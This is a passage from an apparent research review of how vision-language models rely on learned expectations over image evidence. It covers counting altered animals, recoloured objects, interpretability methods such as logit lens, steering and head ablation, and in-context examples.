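Counting errors were the least likely to be prior answers, and this held for seven of the eight models. The models also did worst on counting when the image was normal. Both results fit the view that counting errors come from both reliance on expectation and ordinary miscounting, whereas a model that calls a blue banana yellow has rarely misjudged the colour.

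Models differ in how many of their errors seem to come from expectation rather than poor counting. GPT-5.4's counting accuracy fell from 90% on normal images to 48% on altered ones, and 28 of its 52 errors on the altered images were the usual number, compared with about 17 expected from an even spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on the normal images and 79% on the altered ones. Nine of its 21 errors on the altered images were the usual number, compared with seven expected from an even spread, so they show almost no sign of expectation. The questions may partly explain its low score on normal images. One pair asks what is unusual about the hands in the image, even when both hands have five fingers, which invites a model to find something odd. Alzahrani and colleagues also criticise the benchmark for containing ambiguous images.

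These comparisons assume that the researchers know what a model expects. Three members of the same team, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), later measured those expectations in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*. They gave two open models the questions and options without the pictures and recorded how strongly each model favoured each option. On most types of altered image, the models' wrong answers tended to match the option they had preferred with no picture, most clearly for counting and relations.

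The researchers then subtracted this preference from the models' scores for each option:

corrected score = score with the image − λ × score without the image

The scores are the log-probabilities the model gives each option, shifted to average zero, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A learned rule chose λ for each question, and the answer changed only if the corrected scores clearly favoured another option. On 230 altered test images, the procedure corrected 21 of Qwen3-VL-32B's wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong, a net gain of 7.8 points. For LLaVA-1.6-34B, it corrected 17 answers and made one correct answer wrong. Accuracy on the matching normal images changed by at most 0.4 points.

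This is more direct evidence than the share of prior answers. For the corrected questions, the scores computed with the image already supported the right option enough for the model to choose it once the text-based preference was reduced. But this happened for fewer than one in ten of the altered images, and the gain covers all three kinds of edit, not just counting.

### Names, blurring, warnings and time to think

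Another way to test whether a model could have counted the parts is to change the conditions while keeping the number of parts the same. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the ability. CounterCount's tests of this kind produced these average changes on altered images in the multiple-choice format.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Prior-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
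| Warn that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Turn on thinking mode | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

In most cases where the models stopped giving the prior answer, they gave the correct one instead, so they could evidently count the parts in those pictures. But each gain is only about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered images. The tests don't show whether the models could have counted the parts in the remaining pictures.

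A further test replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, so that "parrot" became "animal". Accuracy and the prior-following rate hardly changed, which matches what Vo and colleagues found for animals. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the knowledge must come from the visual side of the model. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the name in the question isn't what triggers the usual answer. A model that recognises the parrot in the picture may still take the number two from what it learned from text.

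The blurring test was meant to make the subject harder to recognise while keeping the counted parts sharp. The gain in accuracy suggests that recognition triggers some of the prior answers. However, keeping only the legs in focus also directs the model to them, which could raise accuracy even if the model still recognised the animal. Blurring the same amount of the picture but leaving a different region sharp would help separate the two effects.

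The warning told models that some images were digitally altered and asked them to count only what they saw. People's accuracy was almost the same with the warning (97.8%) as without it (97.5%). The researchers took this to mean that people count from the image anyway. But both groups of participants had already seen six altered pictures in the trial, including a three-legged cat and a dog with two tails, so even the group without the warning had in effect been warned. The models had no such practice, and a fairer comparison would show them a few example images first.

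The main results come from models with reasoning switched off. The multiple-choice prompt specified a one-word reply, and output was limited to 128 tokens. The 49.5% average therefore describes quick answers. It doesn't indicate how well GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 would do if they could work through the picture first, since the thinking test covered only two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma-4 models, each run once.

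Results from CDH-Bench suggest that the benefit of reasoning can be larger. Qwen3-VL comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which reasons first. On altered images of all three kinds, the Thinking version scored 17 points higher at two billion parameters and about 8 points higher at each of the three larger sizes. But the two versions were trained differently, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to reasoning. CounterCount tested the same model with thinking on and off, so its smaller gain is a cleaner measurement of the effect of reasoning. The usual answer still made up 77–89% of the Thinking versions' multiple-choice errors in CDH-Bench.

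Larger models generally did better in these newer tests. In CounterCount, the larger models in each open family were more accurate and followed the prior less often, except in Gemma 3, where both trends were reversed. Accuracy among the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL rose from 36% for the smallest to 51% for the largest. By contrast, in the older pairs of models that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger one gave more prior answers. Size evidently has no consistent effect on how often a model gives the usual answer, and differences in training between generations may matter more.

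### Attention to the counted parts

Alzahrani and colleagues also claim that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. They marked the counted parts in each altered image, found the image tokens that cover them, and measured how much attention these tokens received when the model produced its answer. They divided this attention by the number of tokens so that large parts wouldn't score higher merely because they cover more of the picture.

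In Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35.2% more attention per token when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. This is a correlation in two small models, and it has at least two possible explanations. More attention may lead to correct counts, or the parts may stand out more in some pictures, which both draws more attention to them and leads to more correct answers.

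To test for an effect, the researchers changed the attention directly. A model computes attention several times in parallel in each layer, in units called heads. In selected heads, the researchers changed the scores that go into the softmax as follows:

new score = old score + log α, for image tokens on the counted parts

new score = old score + log β, for all other image tokens

Adding log α to a token's score multiplies its weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If the counted parts had 10% of a head's attention, setting α to 3 and leaving β at 1 raises their share to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Setting β to 0 gives the rest of the picture zero weight in that head.

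The researchers tried 12 settings, combining two values of α, two of β and three numbers of heads, and kept the best one for each model. Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, by between 0.90 and 5.78 points. The average gain was 3.3 points, or about 18 more correct answers per model on the 554 images.

Choosing the best of 12 settings on the same images that supply the final score makes the gain look larger than it is. If each setting only flipped 30 answers at random between right and wrong, the best of 12 independent settings would show a gain of about 1.6 points on average. The real settings resemble one another, so luck would contribute less, but it could still account for Gemma-4-31B's gain of 0.90 points. Alzahrani and colleagues call the result an upper bound. Choosing the setting on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would remove the problem.

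They also say that the procedure adds no information, because it only reweights tokens that the model already receives. It adds no tokens, but it does give the model knowledge it didn't have, because a person has marked the relevant parts to determine which tokens to strengthen. This is a little like pointing at the legs while asking how many there are.

The reweighting supports the claim for some pictures, where the tokens held enough evidence for a correct answer and the model had not used it. But about nine tenths of the gap between normal and altered images remained. In the pictures the model still got wrong, the evidence may be missing from the tokens or too vague to count from. It may also reach the language model but be overridden by the expectation at a later stage, which extra attention wouldn't fix. Or the adjustment may be too crude to help. The experiment can't distinguish between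 these possibilities.

### Errors when there is no usual answer

Models also miscount when they have no usual number to recall. *HumanSightBench*, from Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), has 2,876 questions. Three people had to answer each one correctly before it was included, and the researchers removed questions that could be answered without the image. A model passed a question if any of three attempts was right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores of the eight models, with 65.6% overall but only 27.5% on counting.

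One question asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct number is 106. Four models made three attempts each, and their twelve answers ranged from 16 to 171, with only one number appearing twice. GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. Failed counting produces scattered answers like these when no expectation steers them, although answers can also vary far more when the correct count is 106 than when it is five.

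Another question requires reading the text "cirto" in a comic-style bubble. The same four models answered "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, in all twelve attempts. Su and colleagues say a reader would expect this word from the bubble's shape. The agreement between models resembles the repeated answer of "four" for altered animals.

Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove that the models are recalling it, however. When asked which way a little fox was looking, the four models answered "toward the observer" all twelve times, though the fox was looking left. The researchers attribute this to the fox's head, which faces the viewer while its eyes do not. The models could all be poor at reading gaze without having a learned expectation about where foxes usually look. A repeated wrong answer is better evidence of expectation when the researchers can predict it, as they can with the number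 of legs on a dog.

The 27.5% does not estimate how often models miscount in everyday use, because the researchers removed questions that models found too easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also uses questions that models had failed, but simpler ones, and its results were very different. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and the correct answer is four. The 544 questions form groups of four closely related items. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires correct answers across repeated tries and all four items in a group.

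Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, cites the technical report's finding that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting distinct objects. These models can therefore usually, but not always, count a few plain objects, and some wrong counts on altered animals are probably ordinary counting errors. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, as might be expected if the model has already misread the image when it starts reasoning.

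## Recoloured objects and the conflict inside the model

A picture of a blue strawberry tests whether a model answers from the image or from its memory that strawberries are red. Unlike a question about how many legs a puma in a picture has, it doesn't require counting, so bad counting can't explain a wrong answer. Recoloured objects are also useful for studying a model's internal computation, because the competing answers are single words, such as "red" and "blue", whose scores researchers can compare at every stage.

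### This strawberry and most strawberries

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset with 575 pairs of colour images and 877 pairs of size images. For the colour pairs, they chose objects with a well-known colour and found a photograph of each on a white background. They then changed the object's hue to one to which the model LLaVA-Next assigned a low probability for that object, while keeping its texture and shading. For the size pairs, they placed two objects side by side and reversed their usual relative sizes, so that a fly might be 250 pixels across and a strawberry 80.

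Each picture comes with two questions. The grounded answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue. The prior answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is red, whatever the picture shows. Three models with about seven billion parameters each had the following colour accuracies.

| Model | "This", normal image | "This", altered image | "Most", normal image | "Most", altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
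| LLaVA-Next | 82.09% | 81.74% | 84.17% | 37.91% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.22% | 83.65% | 87.13% | 47.48% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.78% | 82.61% | 84.52% | 43.30% |

When the question was about "this" object, recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points, a tenth of the drop that altered counts caused in CounterCount. Most of the remaining errors were near misses, such as gold for orange. Accuracy fell much more when the question was about "most" objects of that kind. The models often gave the colour in the image even though the question was about strawberries in general. They typically relied on the image when the question called for general knowledge, which is the opposite of the mistake of answering "four" for a five-legged puma.

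### One answer followed through the layers

For every token, the language model keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. At the last position before the answer, the final layer's state gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Early decoding, also known as the logit lens, applies this last step to the state at an earlier layer:

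probabilities at layer l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix that normally produces the final word scores. The result is the word the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose LLaVA-Next, which has 32 layers, receives the image of the blue strawberry. In the typical pattern that Golovanevsky and colleagues found for "this" questions, blue is clearly ahead by the middle layers, and red rises only a little after that. For "most" questions, red gains in the middle and late layers, but blue overtakes it near the end and the model answers wrongly.

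The researchers conclude that models start from memory and bring in the image later. The evidence for this is strongest in LLaVA-Next, where the lead switched between the remembered colour and the colour in the picture at least once on 58% of the recoloured pictures under the "most" question, compared with only 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. When the lead did switch in Janus-Pro, it went to the remembered colour more often than to the colour in the picture. Early decoding can also misrepresent earlier layers, because W fits the states of the last layer.

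### Steering toward the image or toward memory

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden state while it runs, to push its answer in a chosen direction. Golovanevsky and colleagues calculated the list, or steering vector, from the two questions:

v = average over pictures of (h with "this" − h with "most")

Both runs use the same recoloured picture, so subtracting one from the other leaves mostly the effect of the question. Adding v at the last position pushes the model toward answering from the image, and subtracting it pushes the model toward answering from memory. For colour in LLaVA-Next, the push toward the image worked best in layers 16 to 19. The table gives the share of answers that flipped as intended.

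| Model | Colour, toward image | Colour, toward memory | Size, toward image | Size, toward memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

These rates cover only inputs that the model had first answered wrongly, so accuracy before steering was zero. They don't show how many correct answers the same steering would make wrong. The two directions can still be compared, and in every model and both tasks it was easier to steer an answer toward the image than back toward memory.

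### Attention heads that favour the image

Steering changes the whole hidden state at once, so it can't identify the parts of the model that carry the image's answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, looked for these parts among the attention heads. They paired pictures of scenes that defy common sense with unfinished sentences. For example, they paired a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the".

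Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma3-12B gave it 100%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and 0.02%, while "sun" reached 26% and 44%. Across more than 430 scenes per model, the remembered word was more probable than the word matching the picture only 27% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT. For Gemma3, the paper reports 24% in one place and 18% in another.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each head. Few heads strongly and consistently favoured one word over the other, and most of those were in the last layers. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture's word and the 20 that most favoured the remembered word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image-favouring heads put 61% of their attention on the image, compared with 29% for the memory-favouring heads and 22% for the average head.

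They then changed the attention weights at the last position:

image-favouring heads: weight on each image token × (1 − λ)

memory-favouring heads: weight on each text token × (1 + λ)

A positive λ favours memory and a negative one favours the image. At the best setting, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the remembered word 74% of the time, up from 27%, and Gemma3 did so 83% of the time, up from 18%. The opposite change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's rate to 16%. Applying the same procedure to 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the image-favouring heads left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a yes-or-no test about ordinary pictures, so these heads seem to matter mainly when picture and memory disagree.

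An unfinished sentence doesn't specify whether the model should describe the picture or state what wolves normally do. Both "sun" and "moon" are reasonable continuations, so the experiment measures the model's preference, not its error rate. It does show that the image can override the model's expectation even when the prompt doesn't ask about the image.

### Copying and removing parts of the computation

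Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested which heads a model needs to answer each of two kinds of question, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" They started with 469 recoloured pictures from Visual CounterFact and dropped two whose old and new colours overlapped. The five models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of PaliGemma 2, and LLaVA-NeXT.

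Their first method was activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. With the blue strawberry, the "here" run produces "blue" and the "usually" run produces "red". The researchers save the state at the last position in some layer of the "here" run, insert it at the same place in the "usually" run, and run the remaining layers. If the answer changes to "blue", the copied state was enough to change it.

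They measured partial effects with a restoration score:

restoration = (gap after patching − gap before) ÷ (gap in the source run − gap before)

The gap is the score of "red" minus the score of "blue", and the source run supplies the copied state. In an invented example, the gap is 4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "here" run, which is the source. If patching brings the gap from 4 to −1, restoration is (−1 − 4) ÷ (−6 − 4), or 0.5. The patch has moved the gap halfway to its value in the source run, and the answer changes from red to blue because blue now has the higher score.

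In LLaVA-NeXT, copying the "here" state into the "usually" run flipped half the answers as early as layer 12 of 32. Copying in the other direction didn't reach that rate until layer 31. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding layers were 18 and 21 of 28. Lietzow and colleagues take the lag as a sign that the image's answer forms by default and that the remembered answer takes more computation.

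They patched one head at a time and found between 8 and 24 heads per model that strongly moved the answer toward that of the source run. Patching shows whether a head can change the answer, but not whether the model depends on it, so they then ablated the heads, removing their contribution by setting their output at the last position to zero.

| Model | Pictures analysed | Heads removed | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
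|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 121 | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 177 | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" even when the question was about strawberries in general. They make up 1.6–3.8% of each model's heads. The paper's headline range of 2.5–4.8% also counts heads that work in the opposite direction, whose removal had much less effect. In the smaller PaliGemma, removing a single head in layer 15 flipped 58.7% of the "usually" answers. In the larger Qwen model, removing either of the two leading heads alone flipped less than 10%.

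These results have a simpler possible explanation. The researchers chose the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, so the heads may carry the instruction given by the word "usually" more than the memory that strawberries are red. If so, removing them would make the model treat both questions alike.

A second analysis partly addresses this by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. In the smaller Qwen model, removing the heads chosen this way flipped 40.6% of the "here" answers but only 1.4% of the "usually" answers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the figures were 32.1% and 3.8%. Image-based answers therefore also depend on particular heads, at least in some models. They were harder to disrupt than memory-based answers, but the word "default" arguably overstates that difference.

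The asymmetry also appeared when the researchers repeated the procedure on unusual scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, with 17 to 33 usable pictures per model. Removing the heads flipped 38.1–59.3% of the "usually" answers and 3.7–14.3% of the "here" answers.

### Spontaneous errors

Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model gave the altered colour when asked about the object "here" and the normal colour when asked what is "usual". This left between 16% and 45% of the 467 pictures, depending on the model. The rule makes the comparison clean, but it excludes every case in which a model is shown a blue strawberry, is asked for its colour and answers "red". The heads that produce "red" when the model is asked for the usual colour may not be the ones that produce it by mistake. Removing the first group of heads in cases of spontaneous error would test this directly.

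Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) did include spontaneous errors in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They asked ten models for the colour of 493 recoloured objects and compared the last-layer scores of the words for the displayed colour and the remembered colour. The remembered colour scored higher in 4% to 42% of cases, depending on the model.

They then checked whether the models had registered the altered colour in those cases. For each object, they measured the distance between the hidden states for its normal and altered pictures. The average distance was about the same whether the model answered with the image's colour or the remembered one, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Probes trained to read the colour from the hidden states were also equally confident in both groups. The researchers conclude that the models perceive the colour but fail to act on it.

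The conclusion is plausible, but the rankings are a poor guide to actual errors in some models. In InternVL2, the remembered colour ranked higher in 42% of cases, yet the model was right about 83.6% of the 293 pictures in a later test. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the correct colour typically ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next words. These models were probably about to begin a sentence with a word such as "The", so the comparison was between two unlikely next words. The correct colour ranked much higher in LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, but only 22 and 32 pictures, respectively, fell into the group where the remembered colour ranked higher.

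Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used patching, but between runs on two pictures instead of two questions. When they replaced the states of all tokens in the blue banana run with those from a yellow banana run, 60–84% of the answers changed to the remembered colour. Replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the same effect in most models. This confirms that the image tokens carry the colour, but it is weaker evidence of how the model settles a conflict, because replacing all of those states is close to showing the model a yellow banana.

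Replacing only the last token's state switched at most 1% of answers to the remembered colour, probably because later layers can still get "blue" from the unchanged image tokens. Patching at that position worked well for Lietzow and colleagues, but their large effects were mostly in the second half of the network, where less of that processing remains.

Steering helped only a little with spontaneous errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used the average difference between altered and normal pictures as their steering vector, which raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models. In Qwen2-VL, steering corrected 11 of about 34 errors and made one correct answer wrong. A more selective method, which adjusts individual features of the hidden state, raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points.

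### Visual information that the answer doesn't use

When a model gives the wrong answer, the visual information may have been lost between the encoder and the output. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing complete VLMs with a direct readout from the same vision encoders, using tasks that require close looking but little knowledge of the world. One task is to find the point in a second photograph that matches a marked point in the first. The direct readout picks the candidate point whose encoder output is most similar to that of the marked point.

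The results for DINOv2, one of four encoders that they paired with the same language model, show how large the gap can be.

| Task | Direct readout | Complete VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in two photographs | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching similar parts of different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
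| Matching artistic style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

Fu and colleagues repeated the readout after the projector and inside the language model. Most of the information was still there, apart from sharp drops in the last layer on two tasks. When they trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable parameters for each component, training the language model usually helped most.

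The readout has an advantage over the complete model, though, because it receives the location of every candidate point, while the VLM has to find the markers and match them to the letters A to D. Some of the gap may come from that extra step. Training the language model did increase attention to the markers and labels.

The prior here also differs from the knowledge that strawberries are red. The VLMs chose the answer letters in nearly the same proportions with a blank image as with the real one, so they fell back on a bias toward certain letters. The study therefore supports the general point that a VLM can hold visual information and fail to use it, but not a specific account of how knowledge about objects overrides a picture.

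Other work is consistent with this account. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in several model families by highlighting image regions that the deeper layers already attended to. For charts, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) locates a main weakness where information passes from vision to language. The attention experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues and the leg-count probe by Vo and colleagues also fit this account.

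### Why the image wins on colour and loses on counts

The models in these studies usually reported an altered colour correctly, while those in VLMBias gave the usual number about three times in four. This difference must come from the tasks rather than the models, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about at least 86% of the recoloured objects in the tests by Lietzow and colleagues but answered only 16.62% of the VLMBias questions correctly.

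Naming a colour requires no counting, and this probably matters a good deal. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that a model's hidden states often contain the correct count, but that it is poorly aligned with the signal that determines the answer. Strengthening the count signal improved accuracy. A model can probably turn a colour into a word more directly than it can a count.

The size pictures offer some support, since they require a comparison but no counting. In tests by Golovanevsky and colleagues, reversing the usual sizes lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that results became inconsistent when they asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, so the models may have been matching keywords.

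Difficulty with counting can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes fail colour questions too. In CDH-Bench, changing an attribute, such as a banana's colour, lowered accuracy slightly more than changing a count did, and in most of the errors the model gave the answer that is normally true.

The size of the edit is another possible explanation. Recolouring changes the whole object, while an extra leg takes up a small part of the picture. The objects in Visual CounterFact also stand alone on a white background. In VLMBias, models did better on shoe logos than on the much smaller car logos, and removing familiar surroundings raised accuracy. But a small region can be enough to override memory, even in a scene with a full background. When Ortu and colleagues blanked out the 10–30% of image patches that the image-favouring heads attended to most in such scenes, LLaVA-NeXT gave the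 remembered word much more often.

The wording of the question explains less. "What color is this strawberry?" names both the object and the property, but so does "How many legs does this animal have?" Models also often answered from the image when the question was about most strawberries rather than the one shown.

Image quality may add to the difference. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 88.9% of the generated colour images were usable, compared with 36.4% of the counting images. Unclear pictures are therefore a greater risk in counting tests, but they can't be the main cause on CounterCount, where people scored nearly perfectly.

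The evidence best supports a combination of two causes: a count is harder to turn into an answer than a colour, and the altered part is usually smaller in counting tests than in colour tests. Recolouring one leg of a normal puma and asking for that leg's colour would help separate the two causes, because the edit would be as small as an extra leg but the question would require no counting.

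## Example images and close-up views as remedies

A few solved examples might help a model that recalls how many legs a dog has instead of counting them, while an enlarged view might help one that can't see the legs clearly. Researchers tested both remedies in 2026, and the results help distinguish the two faults.

### Solved examples in the prompt

In-context learning means putting solved examples in a model's prompt without changing its parameters. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues at Princeton University showed models up to 32 pictures, each with a question and the correct answer, before asking them about another picture.

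They describe the effect of the examples as a shift between different routes to an answer. With two routes, recalling and looking, the formula is:

P(answer) = P(recall) × P(answer | recall) + P(look) × P(answer | look)

A hypothetical model shown a three-legged peacock recalls the usual number of legs 90% of the time and counts the other 10%, and its counts are right 80% of the time. It therefore answers "three" in 8% of cases. If examples raise the share of counting to 70%, it answers "three" in 56% of cases, but its accuracy on a normal peacock falls from 98% to 86%, because recall is always right there and counting is not. If examples work by making the model count more often, they should therefore produce large gains on altered pictures and no gain or a small loss on ordinary ones. If they only taught the answer format, accuracy should improve on both.

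In the study's five tasks, the model has to state how many legs an animal has, what colour an animal is, what shape a traffic sign is, which way an object faces, or where one object is relative to another. The altered pictures include a one-legged swan, a pink raven and a diamond-shaped stop sign. The direction and position tasks test expectations about common poses and layouts, so their altered pictures show objects facing up or down, or pairs of objects in unusual arrangements.

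There are 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones. Google's Gemini generated or redrew both kinds, so traces of image generation can't easily be used to tell them apart. Two people labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the pictures for which both chose that answer. They rejected 426 of the 936 altered candidates.

Each possible answer appeared about equally often in the examples, so a model couldn't improve just by learning that one answer was common. For example, with 16 examples and five possible leg counts, every count appeared at least three times. Where possible, half of the examples were ordinary and half altered. The researchers drew ten sets of examples for each task and averaged the results.

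### Gains by model and task

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model tested, gained 27.2 points of accuracy on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. It started at 86.9% on ordinary pictures, so it had room to gain up to 13 points there, though less room than on altered ones. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures.

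The direction task is the weakest part of this evidence. Objects face up or down in all of its altered pictures and none of its ordinary ones, so a model could improve by learning from the examples that "up" and "down" are common answers in this test. The 235B model's largest gain on altered pictures, 39.8 points, was on this task. Wang and colleagues point out that the 8B model got worse on the same pictures, which wouldn't happen if seeing the unusual answers were enough to improve a model's score.

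They also tested models of about 30 billion parameters from four other families. The table shows how many points accuracy changed between no examples and 16, with ordinary and altered pictures combined.

| Model | Legs | Colour | Sign shape | Direction | Position | Reported overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +20.7 | +11.5 | +9.8 | +6.7 | +3.0 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +1.0 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.2 | −1.2 | +15.5 |
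| Qwen3.5 27B | +16.6 | +13.4 | +16.7 | +44.5 | +6.5 | +30.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | +0.6 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +6.2 | +18.3 |
| Gemma-4 31B | +34.4 | +9.6 | +5.8 | +10.3 | −0.8 | +11.5 |

The reported overall gains can't all be right. InternVL3.5 gained at most 6.2 points on any task, so its average gain can't be 18.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL's reported average is also higher than its largest gain on any task. The 235B model's gain of 2.9 points on ordinary pictures is hard to reconcile with its task results, which range from −6.3 to +3.0. The results by task still support a large benefit for Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, but only a slight one for the other two families.

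Without examples, seven of the ten models with published scores for each task got exactly 30.0% of the leg counts right. The separate gains for ordinary and altered pictures imply that about 30% of the scored pictures were ordinary, so these seven models probably gave the usual number of legs every time. Only one of them, Qwen3.5 27B, gained more than six points from 16 examples.

The choice of examples also mattered a lot. Across the ten sets, the standard deviation of the leg-counting score was 14.6 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 15.8 points for Gemma-4 31B. Some small models got much worse with examples. Qwen3.5 4B fell from 95.0% to 23.3% on counting plain circles, perhaps because the example images made the prompt too long for it. Prompts with 16 or 32 examples can exceed 100,000 tokens.

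### The cost on ordinary pictures and the limit at high counts

On altered animals, 16 examples raised Gemma-4 31B's leg-counting accuracy from 21.3% to 70.1% and Qwen3-VL 32B's from 4.2% to 35.8%. But on ordinary animals, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 6.3 points for the 235B version. The two-route account predicts this drop for a model that counts imperfectly, because once it starts counting, it makes mistakes on animals it would have gotten right from memory.

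Qwen3-VL lost only a few points on ordinary animals, which helps rule out the possibility that the balanced examples simply taught it to spread its answers over one to five legs. A model that did this would get about a fifth of the altered animals right by luck, but it would fail on most of the ordinary ones.

Examples helped less when the altered animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. To test counting when there was no expected number, the researchers drew 450 pictures of plain shapes, 50 for each number from 8 to 16. Examples raised accuracy for some numbers but lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. The researchers conclude that examples can get a model to use an ability it already has, but can't reliably strengthen a weak one.

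### What the model takes from the examples

A longer prompt doesn't explain the gains. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 32B various kinds of examples, 16 at a time, before the leg-counting questions.

| Examples | Accuracy on leg counting |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Plain shapes with counts | 43.5% |
| Animals with colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs with shapes | 25.2% |
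| Blank images with leg counts | 28.4% |

The examples with plain shapes gave about half of the full gain. They contain no animals, so they couldn't have warned the model that some animals would have an unusual number of legs. That half of the gain probably comes from showing the model that its task is to count. The other half might come from seeing legs counted, or from the warning implicit in a one-legged swan. An explicit warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points in the tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, so a warning alone is unlikely to explain all the rest of the gain, although those tests used different pictures and mostly different models.

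The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models. They used the logit lens and a related method, LatentLens, to find words that matched each image token. They labelled a token a prior cue if its words included the subject's name, such as "peacock", and a grounding cue if its words matched what the question asked about, such as "leg". With 16 examples, the average prior cue received less attention and the average grounding cue received more, in all four models they examined.

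To test whether the prior cues cause errors, researchers blocked the model from attending to the image tokens containing those cues while it wrote its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of tokens chosen at random from the rest of the image.

| Model and task | No change | Random tokens blocked | Prior cues blocked | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B, legs | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
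| Gemma-4 31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-4 31B, sign shape | 92.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, sign shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |

Gemma-4's score on leg counting rose by 17.9 points when it couldn't attend to the tokens for the animal's identity. Blocking tokens adds no information to the image, so the information needed for the extra correct answers must already have been available. This is better evidence than CounterCount's blurring test that recognizing the animal triggers the expected answer, because the blurring also drew attention to the legs.

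Blocking is less practical as a remedy because the researchers had to supply the subject's name to find the tokens. It also removes only part of the subject's influence. The model could still use the blocked tokens while it read the prompt, so "peacock" may already have affected how it processed the question. This may be one reason blocking improved leg counting less than examples did.

### The examples that did not help o4-mini

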